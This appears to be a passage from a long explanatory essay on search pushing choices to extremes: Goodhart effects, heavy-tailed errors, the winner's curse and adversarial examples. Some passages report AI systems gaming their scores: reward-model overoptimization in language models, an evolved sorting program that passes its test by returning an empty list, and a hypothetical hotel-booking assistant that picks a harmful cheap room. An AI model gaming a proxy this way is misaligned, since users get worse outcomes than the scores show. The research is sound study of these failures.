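The vinegar resulted from a wrong figure in the data, so it belongs with the errors that make bad options look good. Dantzig reports no such error behind the other answers. In his model, the second pound of bran was exactly as filling as the first, and nothing penalized eating more of it. The doctor's reply explains why the salt limit was missing. People who eat ordinary meals stay below any sensible limit without being told, so they don't need a written one. The program had only the written requirements, without those eating habits to keep salt low.

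Each repair removed one extreme answer but left others that scored almost as well. Bran and molasses, for example, had similar nutritional contents, so one could replace the other. Lists of forbidden actions have the same problem. A list of approved foods would not have helped either, because bouillon, bran and molasses all belong on it. Dantzig was telling a funny story almost 40 years later and may have exaggerated the amounts, but the mathematics gives good reason to expect a series of answers like these.

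### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about advanced AI under the name "edge instantiation". Someone describes a goal in words that fit an ordinary example, and the AI finds the highest-scoring option that fits the description, which turns out to be an extreme case. Edge instantiation is a kind of unforeseen maximum, with the added prediction that the unforeseen option will tend to lie at an edge.

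The researcher Bill Hibbard proposed giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could score highest by making enormous numbers of microscopic smiley faces. The wiki entry *Edge instantiation* explains that the faces are tiny because the solution with the most smiles has the smallest ones. A fixed amount of material makes twice as many faces if each uses half as much, so maximizing the score pushes size to its lower limit even though size isn't part of the score. The entry also distinguishes this problem from ambiguity. An AI that picked at random from everything the word "smile" covers might produce a surprising result, but one that maximizes produces extreme results systematically.

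In another example, someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron with water, and the agent floods the whole workplace. A full cauldron can't become any fuller, but the agent may still choose an extreme plan if it ranks plans by the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Four buckets will almost certainly be enough, but a flood might be very slightly more certain to work. The search can then push the amount of water in the room to an extreme for a tiny gain in probability. A target that is merely "good enough" can fail in the same way if some step in choosing the plan still maximizes something.

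Both examples are imaginary, and both depend on a score that keeps improving in some direction. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that Russell's claim isn't obviously true without such a direction. An agent that drives one quantity to an unusually high or low value will probably push the quantities it ignores to extremes too, but this might not happen if it only has to give each quantity a plausible value. The essay still counts holding a quantity steady among the dangerous goals. Making a quantity as steady as possible is also maximization, as with the cauldron.

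A "bang-bang" controller uses only the extreme settings of its controls, such as a motor at full power forward or full power in reverse, so it always acts at the edge of the permitted set. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) tested bang-bang controllers that learned by trial and error on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and walking. They performed competitively with controllers that could also use the settings in between, and about equally well on the pole and walking tasks when large actions carried no penalty. The extreme actions did no harm because the simulations had no passengers to hurt or machinery to wear out.

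### When the best option is not at an edge

The same experiments point to an exception. When tasks penalized large actions, this limited how well the bang-bang controllers could do. A penalty that grows faster than the benefit makes the score peak at some moderate setting. In a simpler case, a thermostat may set a room anywhere from 16 to 28 degrees, and the score is highest at 21. The best setting is then well inside the range, and a more thorough search finds it more precisely.

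Diminishing returns also move the best option away from corners. Suppose a shopper divides $10 between two foods, and a dollar spent on the first always adds 1% more to the score than a dollar spent on the second. The best choice is to spend all $10 on the first food. If the score instead adds the square roots of the two amounts, with the first weighted 1% more, the best split is $5.05 on the first food and $4.95 on the second. The shopper still spends the whole $10, so the choice is at the edge of the budget but far from its corners. Increasing returns favor corners, as a linear score does.

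Diminishing returns help only when the score weighs one quantity against another. A firm might decide that the first $50 saved on a hotel matters more than the next $50. But if the score includes only price, the cheapest room still ranks highest, and the assistant still books the room 25 kilometers away.

Uncertainty alone doesn't move the best option away from the edge. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), argues instead that extreme values are likely only when the environment is perfectly known. But a shopper who is unsure of next week's prices and wants the lowest expected bill still has a linear score, with average prices in place of known ones, so the best choice is still at a corner. Uncertainty leads to caution when a mistake near the limit would harm something the score measures. For example, a shopper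 who isn't sure how much vitamin A squash contains will buy some extra if the score includes health. Uncertainty about salt would not have changed Dantzig's menus, because neither his score nor his limits included salt.

An optimum at the edge can also be harmless if the limits already cover everything that matters. According to Wallingford and Masters, early versions of the diet problem often set only minimums for a few nutrients, so they produced diets of a few foods in extreme quantities. Their own version has 21 minimums and 16 maximums covering 22 nutrients, and requires calories to match the person's needs. It produces diets of familiar foods that students can imagine eating. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes a similar update, in which the cheapest diet for a woman had 12 foods from all six official food groups, including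 oats, milk, bananas and peanut butter. It also included 0.00724 ounces of beef liver a day, about a fifth of a gram. Such an exact amount suggests that the diet is still at a corner, but a person could eat reasonably well on it. Nutritionists spent decades working out the limits behind such diets, and Wallingford and Masters say that even their diets would fall short of the official US dietary guidelines, which recommend more than adequate nutrients.

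## When does harder search make the chosen option worse?

Stigler's diet and the room 25 kilometers from the meeting were poor choices, but an option can be odd, or worth less than its score, and still be the best one available. To tell these cases apart, it helps to write the score as a sum:

score = true value + error

The error is an option's score minus its true value. It can come from noise in an estimate, a wrong figure in the data, or something people care about that the score omits. If the livestreamed room takes away privacy worth $40 to its guest and the score ignores privacy, the error is +$40. Harder search finds higher scores, but whether it also finds higher true values depends on how common large errors are compared with large true values, and on whether bad options tend to have larger errors than good ones.

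### When errors follow a normal curve

Suppose the true values of the hotel offers, measured from the average offer, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $30. The errors are independent of the true values and also normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $40. An offer with a score of $100 might be worth $100 and have no error, or be worth nothing and have an error of $100. Neither is likely, because large deviations are so rare under a normal curve that two moderate ones are more probable than a single large one. The probability of a true value v, given a score s, is proportional to

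exp(−v²/(2 × 30²) − (s − v)²/(2 × 40²))

This is highest when v/30² = (s − v)/40², which gives

v = s × 30²/(30² + 40²) = 0.36s

The expected true value is also 0.36s, since the resulting distribution is symmetric. (The fraction is the same α that Smith and Winkler use to shrink estimates.)

The highest-scoring of 10 offers has an average score of $77 and an average true value of $28. With 100 offers, these averages rise to $125 and $45, and with 6,000 they rise to $186 and $67. Searching more offers gets the traveler a better room on average, but also more disappointment, because the overestimate grows from $49 to $119. The highest-scoring offer therefore remains the best choice, as in Garrabrant's counterexample on Arbital, even though the errors here vary more than the true values do.

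### When errors have heavier tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than a normal curve allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered someone who accepts any option whose score is at least t, and asked what happens to the expected true value as t rises without limit. They proved that it returns to the average of all options, as if nobody had selected at all, under four conditions:

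- The error and the true value are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. At very high thresholds, the sum of two independent errors exceeds the threshold twice as often as one error does, which means that a huge sum almost always comes from one huge error.
- Large true values are rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(true value > t)/P(error > t) goes to zero.

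In the hotel example, suppose the true values are the same as before, but every listing overstates its room's value by at least $10, and the chance that it does so by more than x dollars is (10/x)³. Half of these errors are below $13, but 1 in 1,000 is above $100. The table compares them with normally distributed errors that have the same average and standard deviation.

| Minimum score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
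|---|---|---|
| $30 | $32 | $33 |
| $60 | $54 | $54 |
| $90 | $79 | $67 |
| $120 | $104 | $47 |
| $150 | $131 | $24 |
| $300 | $266 | $9 |

For minimum scores up to $60, the two kinds of error have nearly the same effect. Above that, they differ because high true values become rare much faster than large heavy-tailed errors. True values of $150 or more are 110 times less common than those of $120 or more, while heavy-tailed errors of $150 or more are still about half as common as those of $120 or more. As the minimum rises, more of the surviving offers therefore owe their scores to error. With heavy-tailed errors, about 1 offer in 108 scores at least $90, and 1 in 2,450 scores at least $150. A firm that draws at random from roughly the top 1% therefore gets much better rooms than one that draws only from the top 0.04%.

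Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. The expected true value rises without limit as search gets harder if true values have a finite mean and no upper bound, and if the error is independent of them and has a tail thin enough that P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors have such a tail.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes whether score and true value in the same sum remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected true value rises as selection gets harder and then levels off, which is the weak form. If the errors instead follow a power law, like those in the flattering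 listings, the expected true value rises and then falls back to the average, which is the strong form.

They also estimate how selective one can safely be in the power-law case. The true value of the selected options starts to fall when the fraction selected is about as small as the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, this happens at about the top 48%. With a correlation of 0.99, it happens at about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real scores come close to. But this rule applies only when true values have an upper limit. In another of their examples, true values also followed a power law, though with a thinner tail than the errors, and the decline began only around the top one in four million.

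### When errors depend on the option

If errors are independent of true values, strong selection may be wasted effort, but on average it is never worse than a random choice. For any given error, an option needs a true value above some level to get a high score, and requiring that can't lower the average true value. Picking the highest estimate was worse than drawing at random among Arbital's ten options, but there the errors were much larger for the bad options than for the good ones.

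Real errors are seldom independent of true value. A hotel room may be cheap because it has no window, which both lowers its true value and creates the error in a score based on price. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example in which the good result fails without it. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. If every option had such errors, selecting ever higher scores would raise the expected true value without limit. Making the score perfectly accurate for the best options removes this benefit, because very high scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as 0. It should be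 1, because the middling options with the highest scores tend to be the best of them, but the expected true value still doesn't rise without limit.

Dependence between true values and errors doesn't always matter so much. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that if the two are jointly normal and the true values vary more, harder selection keeps raising the expected true value, whatever their correlation. If the errors vary more, it may not. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of $10, errors have one of $20, and their correlation is −0.75, so that worse rooms tend to have errors that inflate their scores more. Expected true value then falls by 25 cents for each extra dollar of score. A firm could discover this from a modest sample of ordinary bookings, since the relationship is the same at every score.

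Heavy tails make dependence between error and true value much harder to detect. The same paper constructs a case in which the largest errors fall on the least valuable options, so the chosen option's expected true value falls to its minimum as selection increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which it falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of true value. Only the thickness of the tail differs, and only slightly, with a power-law exponent that goes from 5 for the best options to just above 4 for the worst. Comparing the typical size of errors for good and bad options would therefore not reveal the problem.

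### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

So far, choosing an option has not changed the options. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its relationship with a goal, and two of them involve more than selection.

The regressional effect is the overestimate in the normal example, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure.

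In the extremal effect, the relationship between score and true value is different at extreme scores. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example. Scores are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and each option's true value equals its score, except that the option scoring 1,000 is worth 0. Score and true value have a correlation of 0.994. A random option is worth 499 on average. The highest-scoring option is worth 900 on average among 10 random draws, 939 among 30, 895 among 100, and 367 among 1,000. Choosing the highest-scoring of all the options always gives 0. The scores contain no noise, and a test on a few dozen options would probably find that score matches true value exactly.

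The causal effect arises when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't teach the students anything. The adversarial effect requires another agent with different goals, who exploits someone's use of the measure to select options.

If the options and their true values are fixed before the search begins, and the search only picks one, regressional and extremal effects can occur but causal ones can't. An adversary can't respond to the search either, though one who added an option earlier may have left a trap that looks like an extremal effect. Most allowlists fix less than this. The approved hotels can post new offers at any time, which lets adversaries add options. And if the assistant is allowed to write hotel reviews, and a room's score depends on reviews, it can raise the score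 without improving the room.

### Over-optimized reward models

The best measurements of these effects come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score to select another model's answers or to train that model. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every level of search strength, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true value. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

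They optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins, just as the hotel assistant takes the cheapest of n offers. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so as to write answers with higher proxy scores. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted the formula

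gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and when d is more than twice that value, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. The team chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Because d grows slowly with the number of answers, this sixtyfold increase raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

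Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from the search, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same distance.

With independent normal errors, the gold score could not have fallen, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy would learn to favor length and keep favoring it even where extra length no longer helped. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain a decline. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two public reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, including an approximately normal distribution for 16,000 texts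 written by a language model. They suggest that the decline in Gao's study came from errors that depended on true value. But they tested different reward models from Gao's, and they note that a better search might still find heavy tails.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but the pattern has persisted. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds it remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The survey also reports a result that a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods inevitably produces a rise followed by a decline. This result can't apply to every score, because independent normal errors never produce a decline.

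In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score its choices reached at any number of answers. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was close for all three proxy sizes, and almost as close when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

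So more data supports harder search, but with sharply diminishing returns. Over the whole range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the number of answers compared should grow roughly in proportion to M. Comparing fewer misses available improvements, and comparing more risks over-optimizing. They have yet to test this with human judges. Both experiments used a gold model's score as the true value, so neither would detect answers that the gold model scores highly but people dislike.

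### When the unusual option is the best one

The result in the hotel example reverses if the true values, rather than the errors, follow the power law, so that a few rooms are spectacular bargains. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of $30, offers that score at least $300 have an average error of only $9, and the rest of the score is true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more generally that, for power laws, if the errors have a thinner tail than the true values, the correlation between score and true value among the top options approaches 1 as selection increases. Under these conditions the search should be as hard as possible, and removing every unusual option from the list would remove most of the benefit of searching.

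Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. Financial returns have heavy tails, so rare trades account for much of the profit and loss. Capping the score would keep extreme errors from dominating it, but the AI would then have no reason to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

Lehman and colleagues' *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs on computers by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping those that score well. One team was collecting ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it would have alternatives if a leg broke. They classified gaits by how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which would be useful if its feet were damaged.

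In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and tested each candidate by checking whether the numbers in its output were in order. The search found a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Walking on elbows and returning an empty list would both be very improbable under any sensible reference distribution, so their rarity doesn't show which is the better solution. The robot did move without using its feet, as the team had asked, whereas the sorting test didn't check that the output contained the original numbers.

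## What do adversarial examples show about search inside a tight limit?

The walking robot and the sorting program came from searches with few restrictions. Image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture, can be used to test whether a much tighter list would prevent surprises. The list might permit only images in which every pixel is almost the same as in a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. People can hardly tell these images apart, and the classifier gives nearly all of them the right label. A search can find one of the rare images that it mislabels, which is called an adversarial example.

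Even this limit permits a huge number of images. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ permitted images.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label. One network that read handwritten digits misread every image after changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

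### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this result with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above some threshold. Suppose each pixel may change by at most ε. The way to raise the total most is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the total rises by

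ε × m × n

With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the best-chosen change affects the total in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel goes up or down by ε at random and all weights have the same size, m, the average effect is zero and the typical effect is only ε × m × √n. The best-chosen change is therefore √n times as strong as a typical random one.

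With four pixels, the best-chosen change is only twice as strong as a typical random one. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 1 and a limit of 0.01 per pixel, the best-chosen change moves the total by 100, while a random change typically moves it by 1. If the photograph's total is 20 above the threshold, well-chosen changes of just over 0.002 per pixel can change the label. Random changes of the full 0.01 per pixel would have to shift the total by more than 20 standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10⁸⁶ tries.

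The best-chosen image is at a corner of the permitted set, like the cheapest diet. In a neural network, which has no single list of pixel weights, the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. Goodfellow and his coauthors moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. With ε at 0.25, this single step made a linear classifier misread 99.9% of handwritten digits. A neural network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. With ε at 0.1, another network misread 87.15% of small color photographs. The same method also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. Here ε was only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

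The linear account doesn't fit neural networks exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart. The two images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

Even so, the linear model predicts the distance to the nearest error quite well. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs that gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong. The copies are typically 5.54 units from the original, but the nearest error must be only 0.23 units from it. When they measured real networks, most results were close to this relationship. A small error rate on random changes can therefore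 indicate that a search will find errors much closer to the original.

When a search for changes that fool a linear classifier loses 99% of its directions, it is still far more effective than chance. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), the smallest change that works becomes about ten times larger if the search can use only a random 1% of the dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, random noise would have to be about 100 times larger than the smallest change available to an unrestricted search.

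### What adversarial training changes

The most common defense, adversarial training, is to search for images that fool the classifier and train it on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult case for the network to learn from.

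Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one type of network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. The table gives three of their results. The noise changes each pixel by up to 0.03, and the noise column counts only images that the network labeled correctly before the noise was added. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four search methods.

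| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Still correct after random noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Testing these networks only with random noise would show little difference between them. Under a directed search, two of them fail on every image, while the third withstands the attack on nearly half. However, the third makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

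The best defenses now do better than this but are still far from complete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best undefended model. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, 30 defended models average 46.69% accuracy under attack, even though the limit on changes is half as large.

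These scores also apply only to one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Similarly, removing the bad options that one search found may do little about those that a different search would find.

### Exceptions among ordinary-looking images

Many adversarial examples contain pixel patterns that no camera would produce, so limiting the search to realistic images might reduce errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial task where they knew the correct answer for every image. The limit removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between categories, where people also find the images hard to classify.

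Real photographs can also cause errors that people would find obvious. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs from public websites, discarded those that a classifier called ResNet-50 labeled correctly, and checked the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter. They kept 80, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

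The full collection has 7,500 unmodified photographs. In 2019, DenseNet-121, a classifier not used for filtering, labeled only about 2% of them correctly, while people labeled roughly 90% correctly. The classifiers seemed to rely on things that often appear near an object, such as snow for shovels and hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds. Adversarial training made the results worse. These exceptions could be found by selecting from a large enough supply of ordinary photographs, without constructing any.

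In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for similar failures in four of the best adversarially trained classifiers. They used an image generator to look for pictures that two classifiers would label differently, such as one that the first classifies as a lion and the second as a race car. Each search compared at most 11,000 images and used no gradients. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for 1,008 images in total.

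Individual answers matched the majority of other people's answers 85% to 87% of the time, and matched those of the four classifiers 49% to 51% of the time. The classifiers' rates had to average about 50% because each answer agreed with exactly one of the two competing classifiers, so they show mainly that none of the four was much closer to human judgment than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

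### What an audit by sampling misses

A firm might check its allowlist by examining a random sample of the permitted options. If 1 option in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes no harmful options is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or 99%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the firm would have to examine about 300,000 options. If it examines 1,000 and finds none that are harmful, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the permitted options are harmful.

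An optimizer that compares a million options will evaluate ten harmful ones on average, and the chance that it evaluates none is about 1 in 22,000. Whether it picks one depends on the scores. If harmful options score no differently from the rest, the chance that the winner is harmful is 1 in 100,000. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but harmful options score three standard deviations higher on average, the chance rises to about 28%. With a difference of five standard deviations, it is about 99%. In each case, the audit of 1,000 random options has a 99% chance of finding nothing.

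In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two 500-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, a point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search found points on the spheres that it misclassified. Random points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from the nearest error found, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

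They also proved that on these spheres, any classifier that gets a small fixed share of points wrong must have errors close to most points, and that the average distance to the nearest error shrinks as dimensions increase. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a similar result and concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice, because real images may occupy a more structured part of the space than a sphere.

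An audit can also use a directed search. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had shown that 172 of its 500 safety properties could be violated. Ten billion random inputs per property revealed no violation for eight of those 172.

Their own method starts with 10,000 random inputs, keeps the 10% that come closest to a violation, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats. Each round reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last, so an event with a probability of one in ten billion takes about ten rounds. The method found violations of all 172 properties, and a typical run took about three seconds instead of three minutes. But it requires a measure of how close each input comes to a violation, and a travel manager who has never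 thought of a camera in a hotel room has no such measure for it.

### Does neutral search find the same errors?

All these attacks were designed to find errors or disagreements. An ordinary optimizer looks for a high score and reaches an error only if the error raises the score. The hotel assistant books the livestreamed room because the camera comes with a lower price. Someone who wanted to embarrass the traveler might book a more expensive room with a camera, but the assistant never would.

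Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that neutral optimization can still have a similar effect, because very high scores are unusually likely to be overestimates. He acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for this. A reader suggests in a comment that they are mostly the conditions under which adversarial examples work, including a large number of dimensions.

Neutral and hostile search are identical when any increase in an option's score must be an error. Szegedy and his colleagues slightly altered photographs of different things until a classifier labeled them all as ostriches. Suppose someone with no hostile intent wants the most ostrich-like image among all slight alterations of a truck photograph, and has an optimizer find the one the classifier scores highest. None of these images shows an ostrich, so every gain in the score is an error, and the optimizer will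 select the same kind of image as an attacker would.

Usually, a higher score reflects some real improvement too. Suppose a hotel offer has many features that can each vary a little, and each feature affects both the offer's true value and the error in its score. If these effects are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, an optimizer that maximizes the score reaches 71% of the error that a hostile optimizer could produce, and 71% of the greatest possible improvement in true value. If the effects on error are three times as large, these figures become 95% and 32%. Yudkowsky is right that a neutral optimizer produces large errors even when error isn't its objective, but in this example the traveler still gets a better room. The result is worse than an ordinary room only if the changes that raise the error also tend to lower true value, as with the camera.

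Experiments with images support both sides of this. In one, Goodfellow and his coauthors started from random noise and took a single step that increased a classifier's score for a chosen category. They counted the step as a success if the classifier was then at least 50% confident in that category. Over ten categories, this worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. The step was chosen only to raise the score, and the results still looked like noise. However, the starting images were already unlike anything in the training data. Even without any search, the same classifier confidently assigned 93.4% of random noise images to some category.

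Szegedy and his colleagues searched only real images that the network had not seen in training, and picked those that most strongly activated particular parts of it. The selected images shared recognizable features, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Those parts of the network were not trained to identify a named category, so the search did not directly test whether the highest-scoring image is correct. It does show that maximizing a network's response can give sensible results when the permitted set contains only ordinary images.

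Gilmer and his colleagues saw neutral optimization do harm during training. They set up a simple network to classify every point on the two spheres correctly, then continued training it in the usual way, which rewards higher average confidence in the right answers. Its average score on test points kept improving, but after 1,000 steps a search could find points that it got wrong.

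## What happens when buyers choose from a list of approved suppliers?

Governments often buy the way the hotel assistant does. They approve a set of suppliers, invite offers and take the lowest price. Suppliers know how the buyer will choose and can change their offers accordingly. Governments also record what they paid and when the work was done, so economists can check how the chosen offers turned out.

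### What approval checks

In Italy, a construction firm can bid for public works only if it has a certificate for that type and size of contract. According to *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013), the certificate depends on the firm's capital, the public contracts it has completed, and whether its managers or owners have mafia connections. It lasts five years, with a reassessment every three. Decarolis describes the requirements as mild. Illinois's transportation department, by contrast, lets a firm bid only if it has enough spare capacity for the project.

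Buyers choose among bids, but an Italian certificate describes only the firm. A certified firm may have misread the plans, taken on too many other jobs, or decided to ask for more money once work has begun. Approval also doesn't show how far each firm exceeds the minimum standard.

Approval can make later comparisons between suppliers less reliable. In Arbuzov's model, candidates who have passed one test differ less in true quality than the original pool, while the errors at the next stage are as large as before. Suppose half of the variation in suppliers' scores comes from true quality, which is normally distributed. If approval removes the worse half of the suppliers, true quality accounts for only 27% of the variation in scores among the rest. The average supplier is now better, but a high score is weaker evidence that one approved supplier is better than another.

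### The winner's curse

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a problem with auctions for drilling rights. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains that a tract of land may be worth the same to every company, but each has to estimate how much oil the tract holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), the engineers had noticed that the tracts they won usually held disappointing amounts of oil. They won where their geologists were most optimistic, so these tracts were not a random sample of those they had bid on. This is the optimizer's curse, except that the estimates come from rival bidders.

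When the lowest price wins, the firm that underestimates its costs most tends to get the contract. Suppose ten approved builders could each build a road for €1 million, and their cost estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of €100,000. The lowest estimate is on average €154,000 too low, so if all the builders add the same margin to their estimates, it has to be €154,000 for the winner to break even on average. With 30 builders, it has to be €204,000. Builders therefore need a larger margin when they have more competitors, although they are also more tempted to cut their prices.

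The 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope shows how far bidders' judgments can differ. The winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. Thaler considers these figures consistent with the winner's curse but not proof that anyone bid irrationally.

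Later profits are better evidence, though estimates of them depend on accounting assumptions. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, of which 62% were dry and 22% were profitable. With a discount rate of 12.5%, the average lease lost $192,128. A second analysis of the same lease sales used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the companies made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. The median bidder would have done best by bidding 68% of what it actually bid, and Texaco by bidding 15%.

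Classroom auctions avoid such disputes because the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions among business students at Boston University, selling jars of coins and other objects that were each worth $8. On average, the students underestimated the value, at $5.13. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost an average of $2.01.

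In another experiment that Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, although bidders who allowed correctly for the curse would have earned $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously. Experienced managers of construction firms did no better than students in laboratory auctions where the lowest price won. The experimenters suggested that the managers knew rules of thumb for their own trade but not the general principle. If so, contractors may avoid the curse on familiar jobs but still suffer from it on unusual ones.

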